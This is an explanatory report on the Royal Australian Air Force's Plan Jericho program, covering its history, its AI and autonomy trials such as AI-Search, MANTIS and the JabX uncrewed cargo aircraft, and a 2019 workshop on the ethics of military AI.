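# Plan Jericho and the Royal Australian Air Force's Work on AI and Autonomy

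## What Plan Jericho set out to do and what it became

Plan Jericho is the transformation and innovation program of the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF). Air Marshal Geoff Brown, then Chief of Air Force, launched it in Melbourne on 23 February 2015. The RAAF was taking delivery of a largely new fleet, and Brown wanted those aircraft to work with the army and navy as one networked force by 2025. The name refers to breaking down walls (Barnes, 2018, *RAAF's Plan Jericho*). Around 2018 the program's directors shifted its focus to artificial intelligence, sensing and teaming people with machines. A team called Jericho Disruptive Innovation carries on the work today.

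RAAF officers and the Department of Defence supplied most of the public record on the program. They had a stake in it, so their admissions of problems deserve more weight than their reports of success.

### Fifth-generation aircraft and a fifth-generation force

The term "fifth generation" began in Lockheed Martin's marketing of the F-22 Raptor fighter, according to Wing Commander Chris McInnes in the Australian Defence Force Journal (2018). It usually describes a fighter that combines stealth and agility with advanced electronics, can switch between roles, and merges data from many networked sensors into one picture. The RAAF's example is the F-35A Lightning II, also called the Joint Strike Fighter.

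In a fifth-generation force, aircraft, sensors and commanders share information and fight as one system, though many of the aircraft may belong to older generations. The RAAF's strategy for 2017 to 2027 describes such a force as "fully-networked" and working from a shared picture of the battle, according to *5th Gen*, a February 2020 editorial in Australian Defence Magazine.

Brown's (2015) speech, *Launch of Plan Jericho*, centred on the difference between modernizing the RAAF and transforming it. He granted that the RAAF had already renewed most of its inventory. It had bought or ordered F-35s, transports, E-7 Wedgetail radar aircraft, P-8 Poseidon maritime patrol aircraft, Growler electronic attack jets and Triton surveillance drones. "But modernization is not transformation," he said. Each of these aircraft gathers a great deal of information that may matter most to somebody else, and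 Brown thought the real challenge was to link them in real time. If the RAAF failed, it would waste part of what it had paid for and, he warned, "risk operational failure". He also expected tight budgets well into the next decade, while cheap information technology eroded the lead that Australia's equipment had given it. He expected some healthy scepticism about the plan after the "false dawns" of earlier military doctrines.

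His successor, Air Marshal Leo Davies, illustrated the argument with a story he told The Strategist (2019), the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The RAAF once flew the Mirage, a fast interceptor with a modest radar whose pilots relied on controllers on the ground. Its replacement, the F/A-18 Hornet, could detect aircraft much further away and could also pick up their radars, but crews went on flying it much as they had flown the Mirage. "We only used about 30% of its capability in the first four years," Davies said. The figure is only a commander's estimate, since he did not explain how anyone had arrived at it and had heard part of the story from an earlier chief. The story is still plausible, because an air force can take delivery of an aircraft much faster than it can change its tactics. Davies gave a practical example of the problem for the new fleet. If a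 P-8 crew learns something at 9 am, the RAAF has to work out which parts of it an F-35 crew in another part of the world needs at 10 am, and how to get that information to them.

In 2015 the RAAF had just sent its first full expeditionary package of fighters, tankers, transports and radar aircraft to the Middle East. Air Vice-Marshal Gavin Turnbull, who commanded the RAAF's operational forces as Air Commander Australia, conceded in an interview that these aircraft "are not that integrated". He wanted each type to play an equal part in sensing, targeting and engaging, so that one could stand in for another. That ability "doesn't exist yet", he said, and "we're a long way from where we want to be". The interview appears in a report on the program by the defence analyst Robbin Laird, who was enthusiastic about it (Laird, in *Plan Jericho*).

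### Three themes and an unusual chain of ownership

Brown's speech came with a short booklet, the Royal Australian Air Force's *Plan Jericho*, which sets out three themes:

- **Harness the combat potential of an integrated force.** The RAAF would write new concepts for how it fights and train its units together, mixing live flying with simulation.
- **Develop an innovative and empowered workforce.** Junior staff would get the resources to make changes, and commanders would accept some risk where it was warranted.
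- **Change the way the RAAF acquires and sustains capability.** Equipment would receive frequent upgrades in step with commercial technology, and the unglamorous enabling systems would get more attention.

Barnes read the second and third themes as ways to make the first possible. The goal was a force "capable of fighting and winning in 2025". Brown presented the booklet as a first step, with a detailed plan to follow within six months.

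The program's staffing was less conventional than its themes. In most large reforms, a one- or two-star officer designs the change, and it stalls when that officer changes posts or retires. Brown therefore gave the job to two group captains, a rank equivalent to colonel, supported by a small team of wing commanders and senior non-commissioned officers. They were to build a network of peers across the air force who would design the program, carry it out and stay responsible for it through the rest of their careers, whatever posts they held.

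The first two directors were Robert Chipman, a fighter pilot, and Andrew "Jake" Campbell, who came from maritime patrol and intelligence. In an interview with Laird (2015), *The Co-Directors of Plan Jericho*, they said the RAAF's leaders had deliberately chosen directors from different professional cultures. Chipman and Campbell reported to Turnbull and to the Deputy Chief of Air Force, with no one-star officer in between.

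The later careers of a few Jericho officers suggest that the ownership lasted to some extent, but they don't show whether a network across the whole air force did the work Brown had in mind. By September 2017, Chipman was directing the RAAF's capability planning and still applying the Jericho approach, according to *An Update on Plan Jericho* (Laird, 2017). Campbell had gone to a border-protection task force. By 2025, Chipman was Vice-Chief of the Defence Force, and Jesse Laroche, a wing commander on the Jericho team in 2018, had become its director.

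### The program after two years

Barnes recounts that the team first identified more than 100 gaps in what the RAAF could do and sorted them into projects. By early 2017 there were 16 of these work streams. Katherine Ziesing, who reviewed the program for Australian Defence Magazine that February, found that each had its own goals and budget and was headed by a one-star officer. Brown had kept officers of that rank out of the plan's design, but they now led its delivery. More than 40 other activities came from lower in the organisation, after all parts of the air force were invited to rethink their own work.

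The RAAF spent A$15.497 million on the program in the financial year 2015–16. That averages about A$1 million for each of the 15 streams that existed then, a small sum for changing how an air force trains, fights and buys.

Very little of it went to AI. The air-land stream fitted C-17 transports with satellite communications and Wi-Fi so that soldiers could receive fresh information on the way to a mission. Another stream set up an Air Warfare Centre, which began initial operations in January 2016. The workforce stream introduced a new appraisal system and a scheme for managing talented wing commanders and warrant officers. Under logistics, the RAAF tried software for assembling repetitive documents. In Ziesing's account, the work closest to later Jericho projects was a trial, with Insitu Pacific and AOS Group, of small drones and software agents that would respond on their own to intruders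 on the ground.

Her uneven list of achievements includes working equipment, but also a committee, a concept brief and a plan still waiting for a signature. The stream on managing capabilities was about to close because a wider Defence reform had absorbed it.

The best early evidence on integration comes from Jericho Dawn, a series of exercises and demonstrations. At Puckapunyal in 2016, a communications gateway aboard a business jet linked RAAF fighters, support aircraft and army helicopters, as Group Captain Peter Layton described in the Australian Defence Force Journal. The RAAF needed such a gateway because stealth aircraft use special data links that are hard to detect but cannot connect with those of most other aircraft types. They also carry Link 16, the common military data link, but an enemy may locate an aircraft that transmits on it. The demonstration showed that the connection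 was possible in an exercise. Keeping it working under attack is harder, and Layton counted this among the main difficulties of fifth-generation warfare.

By September 2017 the directors, now Group Captains Peter Mitchell and Carl Newman, faced a different obstacle. They told Laird that security and policy rules stopped them from working with the army and navy at the level they needed. In joint matters, they said, "we have influence but not ownership". The program was supposed to build a fifth-generation force, but after two and a half years they were still trying to settle its defining characteristics.

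### The turn to augmented intelligence

The change of direction began with a judgement that the RAAF was weak at disruptive innovation. Jerome Reid, then a wing commander on the team and later a director, told Ziesing that the air force practised two types of innovation. He said it was "very good" at sustaining innovation, which improves an existing way of doing things step by step, because this made things more reliable. But it was "not so good" at disruptive innovation, which replaces the existing way altogether and carries much more risk.

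Reid explained why this mattered in 2019, alongside his co-director Lyle Holt, in Defense & Aerospace Report's *RAAF's Holt & Reid on Fleeting Nature of Military Advantage, Innovation*. He argued that any military advantage is temporary and may last only seconds on the battlefield, so a force needs a set of advantages to draw on in turn rather than one superb aircraft. In his view, large organisations are poor at producing these advantages because of a "reliability bias". That bias is sensible in people who fly aircraft, and Reid did not want to abolish it, but he wanted a team that stood somewhat outside it.

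The RAAF turned to AI to deal with a problem that the original plan would create if it succeeded. With every sensor in the force connected, people would receive more data than they could handle. Turnbull, by then deputy chief, said in The Strategist's *RAAF marrying minds and machines (part 2)* (2019) that he expected the future force to "overwhelm us with the amount of information that we can produce". The RAAF's response was what it called augmented intelligence, in which machines process the data and people keep the decision. Davies described the idea as an evolution of Plan Jericho, and this reasoning supports his description.

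The directors' slides for a London defence show that September, Reid and Holt (2019), in *At the Edge*, contain the fullest version of the argument. War remains a clash of human wills, so human direction stays essential, but machine processing speeds it up. Competitors will have more equipment than Australia, perhaps just as good, and will study the RAAF for weaknesses. Small and temporary advantages may then decide the outcome, and the RAAF should look for them in the combination of human flexibility with machine speed. Four lines of work followed:

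- **Advanced sensing** would detect and track difficult targets in difficult surroundings.
- **Autonomous processing** would apply AI and machine learning to what the sensors collect, in a form that people could understand and trust.
- **The combat cloud** would be a network that shares data and tasks among sensors, aircraft and commanders at machine speed.
- **Human-machine augmentation** would cover the people, meaning their training, their interfaces with the machines and the concepts under which both operate.

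The lines depend on one another. Sensors feed data to the cloud, as iTnews' *RAAF to set up smart sensing lab at Sydney Uni* reported of a planned laboratory, and the cloud supplies information to the person who decides. To avoid overloading the network, Turnbull wanted each aircraft to do its own processing at the edge of the battlespace and send back "knowledge" instead of raw data.

The argument has two weaknesses. In the slides, Australia's human edge comes from its free society, whose members are said to have grown up making creative decisions under ambiguity. Reid and Holt offered no evidence that this upbringing leads to better combat decisions than an opponent's. The division of labour also rested partly on what machines could not do in 2019. Davies called them inflexible and said they learned "linearly", a description that has dated quickly. The RAAF's other reason for keeping people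 in charge was that nobody can hold a machine legally or morally accountable, which does not depend on the state of the technology.

Layton's article in the Australian Defence Force Journal gives a more cautious account of the combat cloud than the slides do. Everyone on the network acts on the shared picture and so has to assume it is accurate. If one country's forces struck a civilian target because another country's sensor had fed the cloud bad data, it would be unclear who was responsible. Layton doubted that governments would be comfortable letting their forces fire based on data of uncertain origin.

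Even if the reasoning behind Plan Jericho had stayed much the same, its public description had narrowed. The Australian Department of Defence's release *Defence engages nanotech revolutionise sensing capability* (1 May 2019) describes it simply as the RAAF's project to develop augmented intelligence. The description no longer includes appraisal systems or air-base logistics.

### Jericho Disruptive Innovation

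The new name was in use by 16 November 2021, the date of a Defence text on AI training sessions reproduced in Second Line of Defense's *Is the RAAF Ready for AI?* (2021). The most likely reason for the change is the distinction Reid had drawn in 2017. By 2019 the directors were presenting a "disruptive innovation adoption concept", under which Jericho would pursue disruptive alternatives and give them to early adopters while the rest of the air force waited until the technology was proven. The phrase "disruptive innovation" in the new name describes that job better than "plan" did.

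At the 2025 Avalon airshow, the team described its work as digital enhancement, disruptive experimentation and rapid capability development. In an interview for *Air Force innovation with Responsible AI* (Cubbage, 2025), the team's AI lead, Wing Commander Michael Moroney, spoke of a move "from AI exploration to AI integration". The team was still active in May 2026, when its deputy director for disruptive experimentation, Wing Commander Keirin Joyce, was promoting uncrewed cargo aircraft for northern Australia (Australian Department of Defence, 2026).

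Brown launched Jericho in 2015 to change the whole air force, but ten years later it had shrunk to a single team with a remit to experiment.

### Did the RAAF reach its 2025 target?

The founders met at the same airshow to mark the tenth anniversary, and the Australian Department of Defence (2025) published their remarks. Chipman called Jericho a brand that had stayed useful as "a centre point for innovation in the Air Force". He credited it with improving joint operations and the RAAF's relations with industry, academia and foreign partners. Campbell was pleased that the engagement with industry had lasted. Laroche came closest to declaring the goal met when he described today's RAAF as "an integrated and focused force". He gave no exercise result or comparison with 2015 to support this, though an anniversary article from the department's own news service would be unlikely to include such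 evidence.

Outside assessments do not fill the gap. The one most favourable to the RAAF, *The Challenges of Fifth-Generation Transformation* (Adamson and Snyder, 2018), was written by two serving officers, one British and one American. They wrote that the RAAF would be the world's first fifth-generation air force if Australia delivered the plan on schedule. They thought Australia was well placed because the RAAF planned to upgrade its entire legacy fleet within a decade, while most other F-35 buyers would have to run old fleets beside the new aircraft for many years. Their assessment is not evidence that the plan worked, because they made it seven years before the deadline and their own air forces had committed themselves to the same kind of transformation.

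Australian Defence Magazine found "a lot of motherhood statements around the whole concept" but credited the RAAF with a real cultural shift, in which people at every level had a reason to say yes to new ideas and permission to fail when trying them.

Some of the sharper doubts came from inside the service. McInnes reported in the Australian Defence Force Journal that people kept asking what a fifth-generation force was and "how will we know when we get there". He thought the vagueness had been useful up to a point, because it made each part of the services work out what the phrase meant for itself, but that it was time for a firmer definition. In the same issue, Wing Commander Travis Hallen argued that the RAAF lacked effective ways to foster critical discussion within its ranks. If he was right, the RAAF was poorly equipped to tell whether the transformation was working.

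None of the program's public documents sets a numerical measure of success. The 2015 booklet promises a force that will be more agile, see further, hit harder and distribute information more quickly, but gives no baseline for any of these. Three years later, a director's slide deck (Reid, in *Transforming the Royal Australian Air Force by Design*) defined five "attributes of success" (agile, integrated, resilient, informed and collaborative) without setting thresholds for them. Planning dates also moved beyond 2025. Davies's 2017 strategy ran to 2027, as FlightGlobal reported, and Reid's slides had a vision for 2030. Neither formally postponed the 2025 target, but together they made it easy to let the date pass without an audit.

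In 2015 Turnbull said that each type of aircraft should be able to take an equal and interchangeable part in sensing, targeting and engagement. This is the closest thing to a usable test of Plan Jericho, because an air force could check each type in an exercise and publish at least an outline of the result. None of the three officers in the anniversary statement mentioned this standard.

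## What the trials and prototypes have shown

Plan Jericho's first work on autonomy was about guarding air bases. The early trial with Insitu Pacific and AOS Group built on Intelligent Watchdog, an AOS product that uses software agents, which are programs that each pursue a goal and divide tasks among themselves. *Promising partnerships to enhance autonomous capabilities* (2016), published by the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the Department of Defence's research arm, describes how drones, ground vehicles and fixed sensors would work together to detect and monitor an intruder near an airfield or port. DSTG planned to show the prototype to navy and air force officers in mid-2016, but it does not appear to have published any results.

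AOS's *iWatchdog at Autonomous Warrior 2018* describes a later demonstration in more detail. At Jervis Bay, the software received the track of an intruding vessel and sent an uncrewed boat after it. The boat's onboard computer worked out a course to intercept and shadow the intruder, while a camera streamed video to shore. On land, an uncrewed vehicle called Kelpie followed a Land Rover. AOS says Plan Jericho helped fund Kelpie's development. Because the intruder's track came from another source, the boat's run tested the response but not the detection. AOS, which sells the system, gave no figures for missed intruders or false alarms.

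### AI-Search

AI-Search has the most informative published numbers of any Jericho trial. Search and rescue crews get tired looking for a small object on a large sea. The project was meant to give them a cheap aid that would fit on almost any aircraft.

The equipment is a camera and a portable processor running an image detector, a program that learns from example pictures what a life raft looks like. Such a detector typically scores each part of a new picture for its resemblance to the examples and flags any part that scores above a set threshold. A human observer then decides whether the flagged spot is worth a closer look. AI-Search combined several machine-learning algorithms with fixed, rule-based processing and ran on commercial parts, according to Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence trialled in search and rescue missions*.

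The idea came from Air Commodore Darren Goldie, who challenged Jericho to improve search and rescue with a detector on an aircraft. Jericho took the problem to Lieutenant Harry Hubbert of the navy's Warfare Innovation Branch and gave him a month to develop a way to detect an orange hull in a large body of water. He wrote the algorithms in two weeks, in his own time (Kitchener 2019, *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of the ADF's Search and Save Capabilities*). A C-27J Spartan transport then carried the team over the Tamar River in Tasmania to film life rafts, lifeboats and safety equipment. This first flight was mainly meant to collect images for further training. Wing Commander Michael Gan, Jericho's AI lead, said it "worked brilliantly" but gave no detection rate.

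The second flight, off Stradbroke Island in Queensland in March 2020, was a harder test because the raft was floating upside down. Hubbert had trained the system to find an orange top, but the raft showed its black underside. The team used GoPro cameras and two algorithms working together. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Airborne Search and Rescue* (Kitchener, 2020) reports that AI-Search still detected the raft 70% of the time, against about 50% for people, and produced no false positives. Its misses came when the black rubber had little contrast with dark water.

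That is a good result for a few weeks' work with consumer cameras, especially on a target the detector had not been trained for. It is hard to say how good, because Kitchener does not report how many pictures or passes the percentages cover. The human figure may also be only an impression. Flying Officer Katherine Mitchell, who was flying the aircraft, said "we barely saw it 50 per cent of the time".

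The lack of false positives could matter more than the 70% detection rate, because rafts are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera takes 100,000 pictures during a search and ten show a raft. A detector that catches 70% will flag seven of the ten. If it also flags one in 100 pictures of empty sea, the crew gets about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 is a raft, so observers would soon learn to ignore it. If the false-alarm rate is one in 10,000, the crew gets about ten false alarms and seven real sightings, and can easily check them all.

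A test with zero false positives can distinguish these two cases only if it was large. A detector with the worse rate would still produce no false positives on 300 pictures of empty sea about 5% of the time.

It is also hard to tell from the 70% figure how many rafts an aircraft would find. An aircraft takes many pictures as it flies past, so a raft missed in one may be detected in another. If misses were independent, a second picture would raise the chance of detection from 70% to 91%. But a black raft on dark water is likely to be just as hard to pick out in the next picture, so the real gain would be smaller.

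Gan said the next phase would test different cameras and processors in a range of conditions, perhaps on drones. Neither the RAAF nor the navy appears to have published results from that phase or announced that AI-Search entered service. The RAAF ran AI aboard a P-8A patrol aircraft in a 2025 exercise, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). The department credited that system to joint work with the United States and Britain under the AUKUS security partnership, so it does not appear to be based on AI-Search.

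### EDGY and the Salt Ash trial

Group Captain Reid, then Jericho's director, used the AI-Search story to promote a new Jericho program called EDGY Air Force. It would find people like Hubbert, connect them with mentors and money, and "get out of their way". EDGY has since become the RAAF's grassroots innovation program, in which aviators build solutions to problems in their own workplaces.

One of its AI projects came from Flight Sergeant Michael Bott, an image specialist who had to find photographs of the Classic Hornet fighter when the RAAF retired it in 2021. A search of Defence's image gallery for "Hornet" returned more than 13,000 pictures, of which only 3,000 showed the right aircraft. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) reported that, with EDGY's help, he obtained funding and a contractor to develop an algorithm that recognises military aircraft types. Bott said that cutting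 100,000 photographs to 5,000 for a person to review would be a 95% improvement. That figure measures the work saved but not how many Hornet photographs the algorithm would wrongly discard, though missing a few hardly matters for a photo library.

They would matter much more on a surveillance flight. In June 2026 an EDGY team began field trials of a low-cost drone with an AI detection payload at Salt Ash Air Weapons Range in New South Wales. The first flights were to check the drone's fail-safe behaviour and live data link before a complete mission, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). The team also planned to use the data to improve its detection models. The project lead, Defence contractor Simon Doering, described six months of challenging work. 3D printing in the EDGY lab had kept down the cost and time of each new version.

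All of this describes the start of a trial. The Australian Department of Defence had not specified what the drone should detect, from what height or how reliably. By late November 2026, its RAAF news index, *Science and technology*, listed no result from Salt Ash.

### The Jericho Smart Sensing Laboratory

The RAAF and the University of Sydney opened the Jericho Smart Sensing Laboratory on 1 May 2019 to work on sensors. Its researchers planned to put photonic circuits, which carry and process light much as electronic circuits carry current, onto thumbnail-sized chips. These chips could sense chemicals, sound or radio signals, and would suit small aircraft because they need little space and power. The lab's leader, Professor Benjamin Eggleton, and his colleagues explained in the University of Sydney's *Air Force engages Sydney nanotech to revolutionise sensing capability* (2019) that light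 is also immune to the electromagnetic interference that can disturb electronics. The lab also planned to adapt the sensors to Australian humidity and foliage, which cause problems for airborne sensors.

The lab's best-documented product is MANTIS, a four-kilogram camera unit that does not use a photonic chip. The team built it in three months and presented it in May 2021. MANTIS pairs an ordinary camera with a neuromorphic one, whose design is inspired by the nervous system. An ordinary camera records whole frames at fixed intervals, while each pixel in a neuromorphic camera works independently and sends data only when the light falling on it changes. A still scene therefore produces no data, and a fast object produces a rapid stream. Machine-learning software then extracts features from that stream, according to the University of Sydney's *Sydney Nano delivers high-speed smart sensing for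 Australian Defence* (2021).

This design suits Jericho's concern about overloading people with data, because the camera discards the unchanging part of a scene before a computer processes it. The team tested MANTIS at the small arms range at RAAF Base Richmond, filming rounds from a 9 mm pistol and a 5.56 mm rifle. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) reported "promising signs" that MANTIS could predict the speed and path of very fast objects, but gave no error figures. A shooting range is also an easier setting than the aircraft, ships and vehicles the lab had in mind. When the camera moves, the whole background shifts across the pixels and they all register changes, so the software has to separate a small drone from everything else.

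The department said all three services would test MANTIS, but no results from those tests seem to be public.

Eggleton's wider research group has developed a photonic radar that can monitor breathing without contact and tested it on cane toads, according to the group's news page. The group also built a chip that uses light to filter radio signals, and suggested uses for it in radar and satellites. The chip can be tuned across 15 gigahertz and can resolve bands as narrow as 37 megahertz, according to the group's *Photonic chip that 'fits together like Lego' opens door to local industry*. It is unclear how much of this work Jericho paid for, and the RAAF has not fielded either device.

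The lab celebrated its fifth anniversary, and Cubbage reported that Jericho was still showing its smart sensing work at the 2025 Avalon airshow. The public record contains one camera prototype from the lab and some strong university research alongside it, but no field trial of the photonic sensors that the RAAF announced in 2019.

### JabX and Project Camel Train

Project Camel Train is Jericho's plan to move cargo without aircrew, for both short precision deliveries and long-distance transport. The RAAF expects small teams to work from remote airfields and coastal bases in northern Australia, and its crewed transport aircraft are needed for other tasks. Camel Train would link these sites with set flight corridors for uncrewed aircraft.

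The long-range prototype, JabX, is a heavily modified Jabiru J400. Australian Aviation's *Uncrewed aircraft completes milestone flight from Brisbane to SA* (2026) describes the J400 as a four-seat aircraft that owners build from a kit. RFDesign, a Brisbane avionics company, worked with Jericho on the systems that fly it. Jabiru's director, Michael Halloran, told Australian Flying that converting an existing aircraft avoids the time and cost of designing a new one and leaves a seat for a safety pilot during tests. Once the flight systems work, the company would move them to the JU30, a dedicated cargo aircraft that shares 80% of its design with the crewed version. Halloran hopes to sell these aircraft, but his argument is sensible, because the team can find software faults while someone on board can take over.

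On 20 May 2026, JabX took off from Archerfield Airport in Brisbane, crossed regional New South Wales and landed in South Australia. The Australian Department of Defence's *Autonomous flight takes off* gives the destination as both Whyalla and Cultana, a nearby military training area. The straight-line distance is about 1,600 km, but the department did not publish the distance flown. It reported 12 hours of flying, with the flight control system handling take-off, navigation and landing. A safety pilot was aboard, as the rules for experimental aircraft required, and intervened once because of weather.

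This is the most substantial result Jericho has published on uncrewed flight. Flying Officer Patrick Phillips, the project's technical lead, said the team had never been able to test its management system over such a distance. He thought long-distance autonomous logistics was "entirely viable" with small refinements.

The pilot's single intervention deserves more attention than it got, because northern Australia has a monsoon season and a cargo service there would routinely meet bad weather. The department did not explain what the pilot did or what would have happened without one, and Jericho's next step is to remove the pilot. The department also did not publish the aircraft's payload, an odd omission for a cargo aircraft. Dougherty's *JabX uncrewed aircraft completes milestone long-haul flight from Brisbane to South Australia* reports that JabX has also practised on grass and dirt airstrips,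 which are closer to what a remote base would require, but does not say whether the aircraft made those landings by itself.

JabX must also keep clear of other aircraft. Pilots do this partly by looking out of the window, so an uncrewed aircraft needs a substitute. Under a companion effort called Project Arena, Jericho and the Sydney company Mission Systems are developing a compact radar called Boobook-DAA (short for "detect and avoid"). The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported in May that the developers want it to detect other aircraft at least 7 km away, by day or night.

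The warning time depends on the aircraft's speeds. Two light aircraft approaching head-on at 200 km/h each close a 7 km gap in about 63 seconds. If one of them is instead a jet doing 700 km/h, they close it in 28 seconds. In that time the system has to confirm that the radar return is an aircraft, work out whether the paths will cross, choose a manoeuvre and complete it.

RFDesign's managing director, Seppo Saario, said JabX already "has a detect-and-avoid system" that lets it fly safely in civilian airspace. Yet Dougherty reported in July that the team was still expected to begin fitting the Boobook radar. Both statements can be true if JabX carries a simpler system, such as a receiver for the position signals that many aircraft broadcast, but such a receiver would miss aircraft that don't broadcast. Neither Jericho nor its partners seem to have published a test in which JabX detected and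 avoided another aircraft, and the flight to South Australia had a pilot on board who could look out.

Jericho has also tested last-mile delivery. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) announced on 9 July that a C-130J Hercules transport had launched a prototype delivery drone called Aladdin during Exercise Jericho Dawn at Cultana. The department presented the launch as evidence of how quickly the RAAF can bring new technology into its operations, but it is better evidence that the drone can safely leave a Hercules in flight, which is a real engineering hurdle. To be useful for deliveries, the drone must also repeatedly reach the right place and put its load down intact.

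### Automated flight and independent decisions

The department calls JabX "fully autonomous". Joyce, the Jericho deputy director who has promoted the aircraft, has argued for using that word much more sparingly. Joyce (2025), in *Beyond the buzzwords*, adopts three definitions from Australia's uncrewed aircraft industry association:

- **Remote control** means that a person pilots or oversees the aircraft from a distance, as with the MQ-9 Reaper.
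- **Automation** means that the aircraft acts on rules somebody wrote beforehand. If one condition occurs, it takes one action.
- **Autonomy** means that the aircraft plans for itself how to reach a goal in a complicated environment.

Joyce thinks that most of today's impressive aircraft are highly automated rather than autonomous. The department's published account of JabX fits that description. Prewritten rules can handle taking off, following a route and landing. Finding a way around an unexpected storm comes closer to autonomy, and the safety pilot stepped in because of weather.

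These definitions also help separate autonomy from AI, which Defence announcements tend to treat as the same thing. AI-Search learned from examples but had no autonomy, since it only pointed out places for a person to check. Conversely, an aircraft can fly across half a continent under automatic control without machine learning.

Not all RAAF authors use "autonomy" as Joyce does. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) defines it as carrying out tasks towards a commander's intent with minimal input. He counts an ordinary autopilot as an autonomous process, so JabX would easily meet his definition. For Visser, the important distinction is between functions such as flying a formation or sorting sensor data, which he would hand to machines, and command decisions, which he would keep with people. He uses three hypothetical missions to argue that the RAAF should divide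 the work this way, but they are not evidence that the division works in combat.

Joyce uses a scale for combat aircraft on which Level 4 is semi-autonomous and Level 5 is fully autonomous. At Level 5 the aircraft would choose its own flight path, select targets and attack them with no human involvement. He expects full autonomy to be "a challenge for the 2040s", because the software is immature, engines and sensors remain expensive, and countries have not agreed on rules for weapons that choose their own targets.

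The date is the weakest part of Joyce's case. He relies on the 43 years that self-driving cars took to get from a Japanese laboratory in 1977 to paying passengers in Arizona, and a single precedent from another industry is a poor guide to a field moving this fast. The obstacles he describes are more persuasive, and the legal one does not depend on technical progress. A weapons test would not settle the matter either, because an aircraft can drop a bomb on a target that a person has chosen. This applies to the MQ-28 Ghost Bat's first strike on a ground target, which Australian Defence Magazine (2026) reported in December.

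## The 2019 ethics workshop and later work on AI assurance

Plan Jericho began considering who is responsible for a machine's mistakes when it still had little AI of its own to fly. In 2018 the team started planning a workshop on the ethics of military AI. Early the next year it partnered with DSTG and the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, a research body funded mostly by the Department of Defence. The three ran the workshop in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. The 104 attendees came from 45 organisations, including the armed services, universities, arms manufacturers and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

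Wing Commander Gan of Jericho recruited the Defence participants, and Kate Devitt, a DSTG researcher with a doctorate in philosophy, recruited the academics. They wanted a practical method for AI projects. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) does not propose another set of principles, explaining that attendees had noticed that the existing sets could contradict one another.

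### How ideas became topics

Participants sat at eight tables, each assigned a military use of AI, from attack to personnel management. After briefings on military decisions, human factors and civilian AI ethics, they posted "hypotheses" on a web platform called BetterBeliefs. A hypothesis was a simple statement that a reasonable person could accept or reject, and participants could post ones they doubted. Others attached evidence for or against each hypothesis, rated the quality of that evidence and voted. The platform stayed open until the end of August. The organisers reasoned that a claim is easier to defend if many different people have tested it against independent evidence.

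Of the 104 attendees, 56 used the platform. They posted 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, rated evidence 637 times and voted 964 times. A hypothesis had to pass four thresholds to become the basis of a topic in the report:

- **Weight of evidence above 7.** Good supporting evidence raises this score and refuting evidence lowers it.
- **Degree of belief above 0.8.** This is the share of voters who agreed.
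- **More than two items of evidence.**
- **More than 11 contributors.**

In an invented example, fourteen people consider the hypothesis "An AI that advises a commander should always state how confident it is." Twelve of them agree, so the degree of belief is 12/14, or 0.86. They attach three supporting articles, which the platform gives a combined weight of 8, and the hypothesis passes. Then a fifteenth person posts a strong study showing that confidence figures mislead operators. The hypothesis now has four items of evidence, but their combined weight falls to 5, so it no longer passes. If the fifteenth person also votes against it, the degree of belief falls to exactly 0.8, which is also too low to pass.

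The filter therefore favoured statements that had drawn no strong counterarguments. Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that contentious hypotheses ended up with a weight near zero, and they left the low-scoring ones for further study. In ethics, contentious statements may need the most attention. The thresholds were also close to the averages of about 11.5 votes and 2.7 pieces of evidence per hypothesis, so some hypotheses may have failed only because too few people considered them.

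The participants were not a representative sample, because they chose whether to attend and whether to use the platform, and nearly half did not use it. The organisers seeded the platform with hypotheses adapted from an engineering institute's guidelines, and offered a prize that partly rewarded the quantity of evidence. They called the resulting data "patchy". After the workshop they consulted Defence officials before settling on the topics, so it is hard to tell how much of the final list came from the participants. *Ethical AI for Defence* (2019), an attendee's account in The Strategist, reports a general view that the ethical issues were "significant but manageable", and calls this unsurprising given who sponsored the event.

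Devitt had a commercial interest in the platform. She had co-designed it at Queensland University of Technology, which owned the intellectual property, and was chief executive of the company that had licensed it a month earlier. She told participants about this interest, Defence had approved the arrangement, and the organisers used the platform for free. The conflict is a reason to discount praise of the platform, but it has little bearing on whether the topics are sensible.

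The report's cover also states that it "does not represent an official position of Defence". The report is best read as a list of questions that informed people thought worth asking, and is weak evidence of expert consensus on the answers.

### Five facets and three tools

Devitt and colleagues arranged 20 topics under five headings, which they call facets.

| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
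| Responsibility | Who answers for what an AI system does? | Command, and the education of those who use AI |
| Governance | How do people keep control of it? | Proof that it works, resilience to faults, integration with other systems and people, human factors, how far to rely on it, openness about what it is doing, how sure it is of its advice |
| Trust | What would justify relying on it? | Safety, testing, misuse, secure suppliers, dependence on foreign technology, help with making lawful and ethical decisions, treatment of the people whose data it uses |
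| Law | What keeps its use within the law? | De-escalation, and recognising surrender and protected symbols |
| Traceability | What record is there of its actions? | Accountability, explainability |

The law facet had no equivalent in the civilian and American frameworks that the report compares with its own. Under this facet, participants suggested that weapons could use AI to recognise a red cross or a sign of surrender and call off a strike. The report also raises the objection that an enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. That would be a war crime, but a weapon that relied on the symbol would still call off the strike.

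The organisers then developed three tools. The first is a checklist on which a project team describes the military setting, the decisions the AI supports, how the AI works with its operators and resists misuse, and the ethical framework. The team also lists the experts it will employ and the tests it will run. The second is a risk matrix that lists each ethical issue with an action, a deadline and a responsible person.

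The third tool is the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP), a contract document for larger programs. A contractor would use it to set out test milestones, explain how it would supervise subcontractors and answer the five facet questions. A program would need a LEAPP if its ethical risk exceeded "a certain threshold", which was not defined. The LEAPP was still a draft, and it referred contractors to an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI" whose document number was a placeholder.

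A detector like AI-Search, which looked for life rafts from the air, can illustrate how the tools work. The entries here are invented, and Jericho does not appear to have published any of its own. On the checklist, the team would write that the detector supports searches at sea and that a human observer decides which flagged spots to inspect. It would note the danger that observers stop looking out of the window once they trust the machine. It would name search coordinators and human-factors specialists as its experts, and plan tests with overturned rafts on dark water. Two rows of the risk matrix might then look like this, turned on their side:

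| Matrix column | Missed rafts | Use for other purposes |
|---|---|---|
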